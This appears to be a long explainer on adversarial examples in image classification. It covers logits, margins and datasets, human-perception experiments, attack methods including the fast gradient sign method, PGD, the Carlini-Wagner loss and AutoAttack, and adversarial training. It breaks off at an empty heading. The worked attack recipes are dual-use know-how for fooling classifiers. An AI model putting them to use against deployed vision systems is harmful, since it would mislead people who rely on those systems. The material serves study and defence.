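# Adversarial examples and systematic misclassification: how an image model comes to call one class another

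## How an image classifier arrives at one label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled pictures. Such a network can label cats and fish correctly in ordinary tests and still call a particular cat a fish. A person may have caused the error by altering the picture or tampering with the training pictures. The error can also occur without interference, because of something in the scene such as water behind the cat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a change hardly visible to a person could make a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, and they called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

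Whatever the cause, the error ends in the same way: the network computes a higher score for fish than for cat.

### From pixels to scores

A colour picture enters the network as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Networks trained on large photographs often take pictures of about 224 by 224 pixels, the size that *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) gives for one common design. A picture of that size becomes 150,528 numbers, which then pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The results are the input to the next layer.

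By the last layer before the output, the numbers together represent features of the picture, such as fur, scales or water, rather than single pixels. Szegedy and colleagues found reason to doubt that each number represents one feature. They collected the pictures that produced the highest values in a single unit of a layer, and then those that produced the highest values along a random direction, meaning a random weighted mix of all the units. Judged by eye, both collections looked equally coherent. One random direction picked out white dogs, and another picked out dogs with brown heads. A feature is therefore better pictured as a direction in the space of a layer's values than as a single unit.

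The final step turns features into scores. The network holds one list of weights for each class, the class weight vector. It multiplies each feature value by the matching weight, adds the products and usually adds a constant. The result is the logit, the raw score of that class. Here is a toy case with invented numbers, three features and no constant:

| | Fur | Scales | Water | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
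| Feature values of the picture | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | |
| Cat weights | 2.5 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| Fish weights | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 + 1 = 0 |

The picture shows a furry animal near some water. Fur counts for cat and against fish, and water does the opposite.

### From scores to one label

A function called softmax converts logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. For the picture above, e² is 7.39 for cat and e⁰ is 1 for fish, which add up to 8.39. Cat's probability is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, and fish's is 12%. If the list also contained a dog class with a logit of 1, the probabilities would be 67% for cat, 24% for dog and 9% for fish, but cat would still be 7.39 times as probable as fish.

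Softmax converts the logits to percentages without changing the order of the classes, so the label is the class with the highest logit. The label leaves out everything else the network has computed about the picture. A score of 88% for "cat" doesn't guarantee that 88 of 100 pictures with that score show cats. The percentages must add up to 100% over the listed classes, so a classifier with only "cat" and "fish" will divide 100% between them even when the picture shows a bicycle.

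When a classifier mistakes one class for another, the source class is the one the picture belongs to (cat) and the target class is the wrong one (fish). The most important number for this kind of error is the margin, which is the source-class logit minus the target-class logit, here 2 − 0 = 2. If the margin is negative, the target class beats the source class. With only two classes, the margin fully determines the probabilities. Cat has 88% at a margin of 2, each class has 50% at 0, and fish has 88% at −2.

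The decision boundary between two classes consists of the pictures for which their logits are equal. In the toy case, suppose that only the water value grows. When it is 1.0, the logits are 1.5 for cat and 1 for fish, so the label is cat. When it is 1.2, they are 1.3 and 1.4, and the label changes to fish even though the fur value is the same.

Some papers use "margin" for a different quantity, the distance from a picture to the boundary, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) separates the two uses. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) defines this distance as the smallest displacement that produces a tie. *Margin-Based Regularization and Selective Sampling in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) writes the boundary between two classes in terms of the difference between their weight vectors. When the scores are weighted sums, the distance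 is exactly the logit difference divided by the length of that difference vector. For cat and fish, the difference vector is (3.5, −3, −3) and its length is 5.5, so the distance is 2 / 5.5, or about 0.36. Reaching the boundary by changing only the water value takes a step of 0.67. Changing all three features in proportion to the difference vector takes a step little more than half as long.

### Which pixels raise which score

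That formula works for features because the last step is a weighted sum, but it doesn't work for pixels because the layers in between make the relation between pixels and logits nonlinear. An image with a logit difference of 2 can therefore be close to the boundary in pixel space or far from it.

One can compute the local slope of a logit, which is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient has one entry for each input number, which gives the rate at which the logit rises as that number rises. If the entry for a pixel's red value is 0.3 in the gradient of the fish logit, then raising that red value by 0.1 raises the fish logit by about 0.03. If the entry is negative, lowering the red value raises the logit. The gradient of the fish logit minus the gradient of the cat logit shows which changes raise the fish logit relative to the cat logit.

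Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximate the class score near a given picture as a weighted sum of the pixels, with the gradient as the weights. The approximation is good only for small changes to the picture. The gradient takes little computation because back-propagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, yields all of it in one backward pass through the network. Training uses those slopes to adjust the network's weights, whereas the input gradient measures how the score would change if the pixels were adjusted and the network's weights stayed fixed.

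The gradient does carry information about the object. Simonyan and colleagues marked the pixels with the largest gradient entries, grew the marked areas into regions of similar colour and drew boxes around the regions. In the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, the boxes had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning system. That is poor for a localisation method, but surprisingly good given that the network had learned from labels alone, without any information about where objects were.

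They also started from a blank image and repeatedly changed it to raise the score of one class. They used the logit rather than the softmax probability, because the probability of a class can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Similarly, when an image's label changes from cat to fish, the fish logit may have risen or the cat logit may have fallen, and the label alone doesn't show which.

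### Three designs

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture, applying the same pattern detector at every position. If the cat moves to the left, the detected pattern also moves to the left. Many such networks average the features over all positions before computing the logits. Because the last step is a weighted sum, the logit for the whole picture equals the average of the logits computed at each position separately. A stretch of water that fills half of the picture therefore contributes half of the logits in that average. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reads class scores from these separate positions.

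The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and processes the vectors as a language model processes words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In each layer, an operation called self-attention rebuilds every patch's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the patches, so distant parts of the picture can affect one another from the first layer. One extra vector gathers the information for classification, and the logits are computed from it. Convolutional networks have neighbourhood and position built into every layer, while a vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the 2020 models scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks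 of similar size. After training on 14 million to 300 million pictures, they matched or beat the convolutional networks.

Unlike a standard classifier, CLIP gets its class weights from text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image network and a text network together on 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying texts from the internet. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training pushed the vectors of true pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, the user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat." and "A photo of a fish.", and CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each sentence's vector, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. A multiplier enlarges the similarities, softmax turns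 them into probabilities, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

The multiplier can turn a small difference between similarities into a confident-looking answer. Radford and colleagues set the multiplier through training, with a cap of 100. At that cap, made-up similarities of 0.27 for the cat sentence and 0.25 for the fish sentence become logits of 27 and 25, which again give 88% for cat.

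The last step in CLIP is thus the same as in the other designs, except that a sentence's vector replaces each class weight vector. In 2021, the best version labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly without having used any of ImageNet's training pictures. An older convolutional network that had trained on all of them did about as well. Users can define CLIP's classes by writing sentences, and a change of wording alone can change the label a picture gets. Using the template "A photo of a" instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 different templates added another 3.5. A bare class name can also be ambiguous. In a set of pet photographs, "boxer" could as easily mean an athlete as a breed of dog.

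### The two standard datasets

Much of the research on these errors uses two collections of labelled pictures, the smaller of which is CIFAR-10. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes that don't overlap. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels, stored as 3,072 numbers. 50,000 pictures are for training and 10,000 are for testing, with 1,000 test pictures per class. The ten classes include cat but not fish. The companion set, CIFAR-100, has five classes of fish but no domestic cat.

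ImageNet is the larger collection, and in most papers "ImageNet" means the part used for a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the size of that part since 2012 as 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures (50 per class) and 100,000 test pictures. Cats are divided into classes such as tabby, Persian cat, Siamese cat and Egyptian cat, and fish into tench, goldfish, sturgeon, puffer and many others, with no class called simply "cat" or "fish". On ImageNet, a cat called a fish would therefore be, for example, a tabby labelled as a tench.

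Every ImageNet picture has exactly one label. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have been too expensive. They note that a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and an algorithm cannot determine which label is expected. The ImageNet contest therefore allowed five answers per picture and counted a success if any of them matched (top-5 accuracy). Top-1 accuracy, the stricter measure, counts only the highest-scoring class.

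The single label is also less reliable than it looks. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), it typically reflects the search query that retrieved the picture, and often does not name the most prominent object. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), trained annotators relabeled the pictures of 625 classes, marking every ImageNet object they found. Roughly 40% of the pictures needed more than one label, and about 5% contained nothing that any ImageNet class describes. Russakovsky and colleagues had earlier checked 1,500 test pictures by hand and found only five wrong labels, or 0.3%. The newer figures come from a selected subset of the classes, and the annotators saw a model's 20 best guesses, which may have influenced them. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore, and some of the errors counted in any ImageNet test will be wrong labels, or cases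 where the network named another object that is in the picture.

### Which class gets mistaken for which

Accuracy alone cannot show that cats turn into fish. A confusion matrix can. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell holds a number of test pictures. (Some authors swap rows and columns, so it pays to check.) The counts below are invented, for a classifier with three classes and 1,000 test pictures of each:

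| True class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 880 | 90 | 30 |
| Dog | 100 | 885 | 15 |
| Fish | 6 | 4 | 990 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 2,755 of 3,000, for an accuracy of 92%. The cell in the cat row and the fish column holds 30, so the classifier labeled 3% of the cats as fish. It labeled only 6 fish as cats. Another classifier could reach the same 92% while labeling no cats as fish and confusing cats with dogs more often, a mistake most people would find much easier to forgive.

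For a time, the contest's organisers also scored algorithms by how far apart the true and predicted classes were in ImageNet's hierarchy of concepts, so that confusing two breeds of dog was penalised less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. They dropped this measure because it ranked the competitors in the same order as the simpler measures. That is a fair reason in a contest, but a ranking of competitors doesn't help someone who wants to know about one particular pair of classes.

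On ImageNet the full confusion matrix has a million cells, and the validation set has only 50 pictures for each row. A single tabby labelled as a tench gives a confusion rate of 2%, so a rate like that needs a statistical test before anyone tries to explain it.

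## What counts as an adversarial example and what counts as a systematic error

An adversarial example is usually defined as a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it a different label. If the original is a photograph of a cat, x is its list of pixel values and δ is the alteration, or perturbation. The altered picture x + δ is an adversarial example if its label differs from that of x and δ is no larger than a limit ε chosen in advance. The definition doesn't depend on what a person would see, but researchers normally set ε low enough that the cat still looks like a cat. They use the limit in place of human judgement, which would take too long to collect for every picture.

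### Measuring the size of a change

Most work measures the size of a perturbation in one of two ways. One is the L-infinity size, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. Under an L-infinity limit of 4/255, each of the 150,528 numbers may change by up to 4 of the 255 brightness levels. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* describes a limit of 3/255 as virtually imperceptible and shows 30/255 only as an exaggerated illustration.

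The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the total change but not where the change goes. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L2 limit of 3 allows an attacker to move every number by about 2 brightness levels, or to turn three black pixels white and change nothing else. By comparison, the largest possible distance between two pictures of this size is about 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, according to Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They estimate that people's recognition withstands random changes up to about 30.

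Neither measure tracks visibility closely. Moving the whole cat one pixel to the left can produce a large L2 change that nobody would notice.

Researchers can fix ε and count how many pictures an attack flips, or look for the smallest change that flips each picture. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest L2 change that produced a chosen label while keeping all pixel values in their valid range. On AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, averaged over 64 pictures, was less than 2 brightness levels. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists within some distance, but a failed attack doesn't prove that none exists, since a better attack might have found one.

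### Three readings of "wrong"

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions of an adversarial example from earlier theoretical work. "Prediction change", the usual one, requires only that the model's label change. "Error region" requires the label to be wrong for the altered picture. "Corrupted instance" requires the label to differ from the true class of the original picture. The cases below, which all start from a picture of a cat, show where the definitions differ.

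| What happens | Prediction change | Error region | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label goes from cat to fish, people still see a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label was already fish and stays fish, people still see a cat | No | Yes | Yes |
| Label was fish and becomes cat, people still see a cat | Yes | No | No |
| Label goes from cat to fish, people now see a fish | Yes | No | Yes |
| Label stays cat, people now see a fish | No | Yes | No |

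The usual definition awkwardly counts the third row, a corrected label, as a successful attack. In practice the readings nearly coincide, because an accurate network is usually right about the original and a small change rarely alters the true class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call the condition that the true class stays the same the proximity assumption. When both conditions hold, every flipped label belongs in the first row.

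Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, in effect used the corrupted-instance reading. They counted a label as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the clean original. They also pointed out that the change to the image need not be invisible, and the label it produces need not differ from human judgement. If the definition required either, adversarial examples for humans could not exist.

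### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Making a model label a cat as a fish is therefore a targeted attack. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet tabby might succeed by producing "Egyptian cat", which few people would call a failure to recognise cats. In the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, targeted attacks needed only a modestly larger change to the image than untargeted ones, and the difference shrank as image resolution rose. Some pairs of classes are harder than others, so an average over all pairs may be a poor guide to cat and fish.

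Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and must either query the network and observe its outputs, or build the change on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Gaziv and colleagues use "gray-box" for a case in between, where the substitute has the same design and kind of training but started from different random weights. Transfer can work well. Elsayed and colleagues built changes on ten networks, and these succeeded against two other networks between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the classes and the condition. A claim that a network resists attack is therefore incomplete unless it states how the size of the change is measured, the limit on that size, and what the attacker knows. Tampering with the training pictures falls outside the definition, which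 takes the trained network as given.

### When an error is systematic

"Adversarial" describes one picture in relation to one network, while "systematic" describes a rate over many pictures, so a single tabby labelled as a tench is not a systematic error. Usage varies, but here an error is systematic if the network labels a high share of the pictures of one source class as one target class, and other pairs of classes don't show the same rate.

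The rate at which cats are labelled as fish can be compared with the rate for other classes labelled as fish, and with the rate at which cats are given other wrong labels. In the invented confusion matrix of the previous section, the network labelled 3% of cats as fish, twice the 1.5% rate for dogs. It labelled 9% of cats as dogs, three times the rate at which it labelled them as fish. If it labelled 3% of every other class as fish too, the fault would lie with the fish class (the constant in its logit might be too large) rather than with anything particular to cats.

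A low overall error rate can include a much higher rate in one setting. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 test cats sat beside water, and 20 of the 30 cats labelled fish were among them. The error rate is then 40% beside water and about 1% elsewhere. The error is systematic in that setting, although the overall rate of 3% might not have attracted attention.

The two categories can overlap. If a targeted attack makes a network label every cat image as a fish, the cat-to-fish error rate is 100%, but that rate measures the attack's success, and the same network may never confuse the two classes on ordinary photographs.

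### Noise, nonsense images and hard photographs

Random noise can also cause errors, but it has to be much larger than an attack's changes because it mostly misses the directions the network is sensitive to. In tests on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (on the 0 to 1 scale) caused no errors in one small network, while tailored changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every picture. When the noise was ten times as strong, people could hardly read the digits, but the accuracy was still 51%.

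Visible patterns can also cause misclassification, even when nobody has fitted them to an individual picture. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), people and networks classified pictures under geometric masks of increasing opacity. The networks' accuracy fell steeply, while people's fell gradually. At an opacity setting of 128, even the best networks misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people got right.

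"Fooling images" are images that people cannot recognise but a network labels with high confidence. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) recounts the original result, in which an evolutionary search produced such images. They do not start from an object, so they have no source class and there is no margin between cat and fish to explain. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that training teaches a classifier to separate classes of objects from one another, but not necessarily from arbitrary patterns.

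Researchers disagree about whether these images are meaningless to people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could anticipate the machine's label for many kinds of adversarial image, including ones that resemble television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. They attributed what remained to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. This objection is serious because a person choosing between two labels can often guess the machine's choice without seeing the object in the image.

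Unmodified photographs can fool networks too. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The team collected candidate photographs and kept ones that a standard convolutional network, ResNet-50, got wrong. Nobody altered the pixels, so there is no original x and no δ, and the usual definition of an adversarial example doesn't apply despite the paper's title. A low score on ImageNet-A doesn't give an ordinary error rate either, because the team chose the pictures for their difficulty. That difficulty is also partly specific to one family of models. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP labelled 77% of the collection correctly, against 3% for an older convolutional network. If a model labelled an ImageNet-A photograph of a cat as a fish, that would be one natural error, and only a count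 over many cats could show whether it belonged to a pattern.

### Three hard cases

A photograph may show a cat beside a real fish but be labelled only "cat" in the dataset. Under the error-region and corrupted-instance readings, every picture has exactly one true label, an assumption that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state openly. The answer "fish" is then an error, although it correctly names something in the picture. If a tiny perturbation changes the prediction from cat to fish, the attacker has only changed which of the two objects the network names. Such pictures are poor evidence that a network mistakes cats for fish, and anyone counting systematic errors should set them aside or give them two labels.

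Some models label a cat as a fish when it wears a paper tag with the word "fish" on it. People still see a cat, so the label is wrong on any sensible reading. But the change is very large by the usual measures. A white tag of 60 by 40 pixels over mid-grey fur has an L2 size of about 42 and changes individual pixel values by about 128 brightness levels. The tagged image counts as an adversarial example only if the definition rests on the attacker's intent to cause a mistake and doesn't limit the size of the change. If the tag happened to be there when someone took the photograph, the error is a natural one.

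The remaining case is a cat altered until people also see a fish. The label "fish" is then arguably right for the new picture, so the picture is an adversarial example under the corrupted-instance reading but not under the error-region reading. Whether changes within a small limit can have this effect depends on how people respond to them, which researchers have tested directly.

### Experiments on human observers

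Nobody can compute gradients for a human brain, so Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool image models would transfer to people. They designed each change to push ten convolutional networks toward a chosen class, after adding to each network a first layer that blurs the picture away from its centre, roughly as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels (the L-infinity size), which is visible on a screen but generally leaves the object recognisable to anyone with time to look. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

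A visible change might raise the error rate simply by spoiling the picture, so the experiment had two safeguards. In the first, the team turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept the amount of change the same but put it in the wrong places. This control changed at most 1.5% of the two test networks' labels. In the second, neither available answer was correct. For example, a person choosing between cat and dog might see an aeroplane with a perturbation aimed at "dog". People chose the targeted class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes (cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage).

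When the correct answer was available, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked cats and dogs than on clean ones, and 22 of 35 were less accurate than on the upside-down control. The comparison with the control is fairer, and it shows an effect that is real on average but far from universal. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), a team that included all seven researchers from the 2018 study, measured the size of the effect in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, error rates were 4 to 9 percentage points higher than on the control (95% confidence interval). When a separate group judged cats and dogs without a time limit, their error rates were 13.5% and 8.9%, so part of the effect may come from the perturbation hiding useful detail.

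Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and cut the size of the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness levels. In one of these experiments, 389 people saw two altered versions of the same picture, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and chose the more cat-like one. Both versions showed the same object, so people could not choose based on the object alone. At a size of 2 levels, people chose the version the networks predicted 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had not been used to build the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. People made few errors when asked to name the object in a single altered picture, even at 16 levels. The experiment therefore shows that people are slightly sensitive to the same changes as the networks, but not that they mistake cats for trucks.

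Gaziv and colleagues found a much larger effect by changing the network that guides the attack. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories, including cat and fish. Changes built with an ordinary network hardly affected their choices, but changes built with a network that had undergone adversarial training (training on attacked pictures with their correct labels) affected them strongly. At an L2 size of 30, untargeted attacks of this second kind led participants to name a category other than the original in about 90% of reports. Targeted attacks led them to name the target category in 60% of reports, against about 11% by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category to the same L2 size had no such effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to the results.

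These results refute the claim that people are unaffected by adversarial changes, though the claim is nearly true for small changes built with ordinary networks. They also show that the proximity assumption can fail at an L2 size of 30, even though random changes of that size do no harm. A size of 30 is still large, roughly ten times what Szegedy and colleagues needed to relabel pictures on AlexNet. If most people report an altered picture of a cat as a fish, a model that does the same is not clearly making an error. *L-WISE* (2024) used the same technique to help people learn to tell categories apart, by strengthening the correct category in pictures.

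Adversarially trained networks can still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 pictures, each designed so that two adversarially trained networks would give confident but different labels, and asked sixty people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks agreed with people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other people matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time.

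The near-chance figures need careful reading because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so the average over the four had to be about 50% whatever people said. The informative result is that people did not favour any one network. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that matched human judgement would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored below 50%.

Stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that adversarial training keeps labels steady near natural photographs but does not directly train networks where to place the boundary between two classes farther away. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust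 accuracy, the share of pictures still labelled correctly under attack, did not agree more closely with people.

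## Computing a change that turns a cat image into a fish, and training against it

Someone who has a network's weights can calculate a small change that will make it call a cat a fish. The gradient of the margin between the two classes shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value favors fish, and the attacker moves each value slightly in that direction. The arithmetic is simplest in a linear model, where the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values.

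### A linear model in numbers

Suppose a picture has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and each value has a weight of either 0.002 or −0.002 in the cat-minus-fish margin. For one picture of a cat, the margin is 3, which gives cat a probability of 95%. An attacker may change each value by up to 3 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.0118. Lowering a value with a positive weight by that amount, or raising one with a negative weight, takes 0.0000235 off the margin. Each reduction is tiny, but the 150,528 reductions add up to 3.54. The margin falls to −0.54, which gives fish a probability of 63%.

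Suppose the attacker moves every value by the same 3 levels but chooses up or down at random. About half of the contributions raise the margin, and they nearly cancel the rest. The typical sum of random signs grows with the square root of their number. That square root is 388 here, so the margin shifts by only about 0.01. The random and deliberate changes have the same L-infinity size and the same L2 size, but the deliberate one shifts the margin 388 times as much. Random changes would need a size of nearly 1,000 brightness levels to shift the margin by 3, which is impossible because the scale has only 255.

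In this example, the smallest limit at which a change can make the model classify the image as a fish is 2.54 levels. Real pictures are slightly more complicated, because some values are already at 0 or 1 and cannot move further, and because weights differ in size. Under an L-infinity limit, the best change still moves every value by the full amount, in the direction given by the sign of its weight. An L2 limit restricts the total size of the change, so the best change moves each value in proportion to its weight.

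### From one step to many

A deep network is not linear, but its gradient supplies a linear approximation near a given picture. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, applies the recipe above to that approximation. It uses the training loss J, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class and so rises as that probability falls:

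x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, cat))

The attacker runs the picture through the network, uses back-propagation to get the slope of J for every pixel value, and keeps only the sign of each slope. Each value then moves by the full ε in that direction, whether its slope was 0.3 or 0.0001, and any result below 0 or above 1 goes back to the end of the range. This version accepts any wrong class. To aim at fish, the attacker lowers the loss for the label "fish" instead:

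x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, fish))

One large step can fail because the slopes change along the way. Let a and b be the changes to two pixel values, as fractions of the limit, and let the margin be 0.5 − 0.4a − 0.1b + 0.4ab. At the start, raising either value lowers the margin, so the one-step method sets both to 1. The margin is then 0.4 and the label is still cat. Steps of half the limit, with a fresh gradient before each one, do better:

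| Step | a | b | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

After the first step, the slope for b has changed sign, so b reverses direction. At step 3 the rule would take a to 1.5, but the method cuts it back to 1. This cutting back is the projection in projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind.

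Dong (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, writes the repeated step as follows, where α is the step size and "clip" is the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ, cat)))

For most experiments, Dong used a step size of 15% of the limit, with 20 steps for white-box attacks. If a pixel starts at level 100 and the limit is 8 levels, the projection keeps it between 92 and 108. Under an L2 limit, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε.

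PGD usually starts from a random point within the limit, not from the original picture. A run can get stuck where no small step raises the loss, so attackers repeat it from several random starts and count the attack as successful if any run changes the model's label. The targeted form computes the loss for the label "fish" and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

### The Carlini-Wagner loss

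An attack that uses the loss J can fail by accident because the slope of J can round to zero. With two classes, this slope equals the slope of the margin multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. At a margin of 3, that probability is 4.7%, which is large enough for the attack to work. Multiplying all the network's logits by 100 changes no labels and leaves the network exactly as easy to fool, but it raises the margin to 300. The probability of fish is then about 10⁻¹³⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Every slope and its sign become zero, so the attack never changes the image.

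Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner avoided this in 2017 by using logits. For a targeted attack, their loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target. With logits of 5 for cat, 4 for dog and 2 for fish, the loss is 5 − 2 = 3, and reducing it lowers the cat logit and raises the fish logit. If the cat logit falls to 3.8 while the dog logit stays at 4, the loss uses the dog logit instead. The loss is negative once fish has the highest logit. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the slopes 100 times as large but doesn't change their signs.

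In its full form the attack searches for the smallest change that works, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · max(highest other logit − fish logit, −κ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much weight the label gets relative to that size. If c is too small, the search returns a tiny change that doesn't flip the label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker therefore tries several values and narrows the range to find the best one. The constant κ is the lead fish must have over every other class before the second term stops mattering. When κ is 0, any lead is enough.

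### Why AutoAttack combines several attacks

Any one attack can fail even when the network isn't robust, for example because the step size is poor or the loss is flat. AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein (2020), therefore runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't change it. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient.

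A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues show the effect in *RobustBench*, a software library with a public leaderboard of defences, using 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and one adversarially trained network. The network labelled 46 of the 50 correctly before any attack. An ordinary PGD attack left 29 correct, the first part of AutoAttack left 27, and adding the second part left 26. Fifty pictures are too few to rate the network, whose leaderboard score is 59.53%.

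*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool. But Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that the measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

### Training on attacked pictures

The same attacks can serve as training material. Adversarial training looks for the weights w that solve

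minimum over w of the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(w; x + δ, y) ]

where y is the correct label of picture x and the average runs over the training pictures. For each batch of pictures, the inner maximum calls for an attack on the network as it currently stands, usually a few steps of PGD. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked pictures, with "cat" still as the label of the altered cats. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed. With 10 attack steps, each adjustment takes about 11 backward passes where ordinary training takes one.

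In the linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The attack always reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 3.54 in the example, so adversarial training is ordinary training with that penalty subtracted from the margin. Moving weight onto pixel values that differ a lot between cats and fish helps, but halving all the weights doesn't, because it halves the margin too. Suppose that one value is on average only 2 levels brighter in cats than in fish, or 1 level to either side of the midpoint. It is a useful cue on ordinary pictures, but an attacker who can change it by 3 levels can more than reverse the difference. Adversarial training drops such cues, which lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures (clean accuracy) when many of the dropped cues were informative together.

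A common variant called TRADES makes this tradeoff explicit by adding the loss on the clean picture to β times a measure of how much the attack changes the network's probabilities. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected, but it also lowered robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%, even though a higher β gives robustness more weight.

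More data had a much larger effect. When Wu and colleagues trained only on CIFAR-10 pictures, the network reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. Replacing 90% of the training mix with pictures from an image generator raised these to 94.4% and 73.8%. So part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training comes from having too few pictures.

### What the training costs

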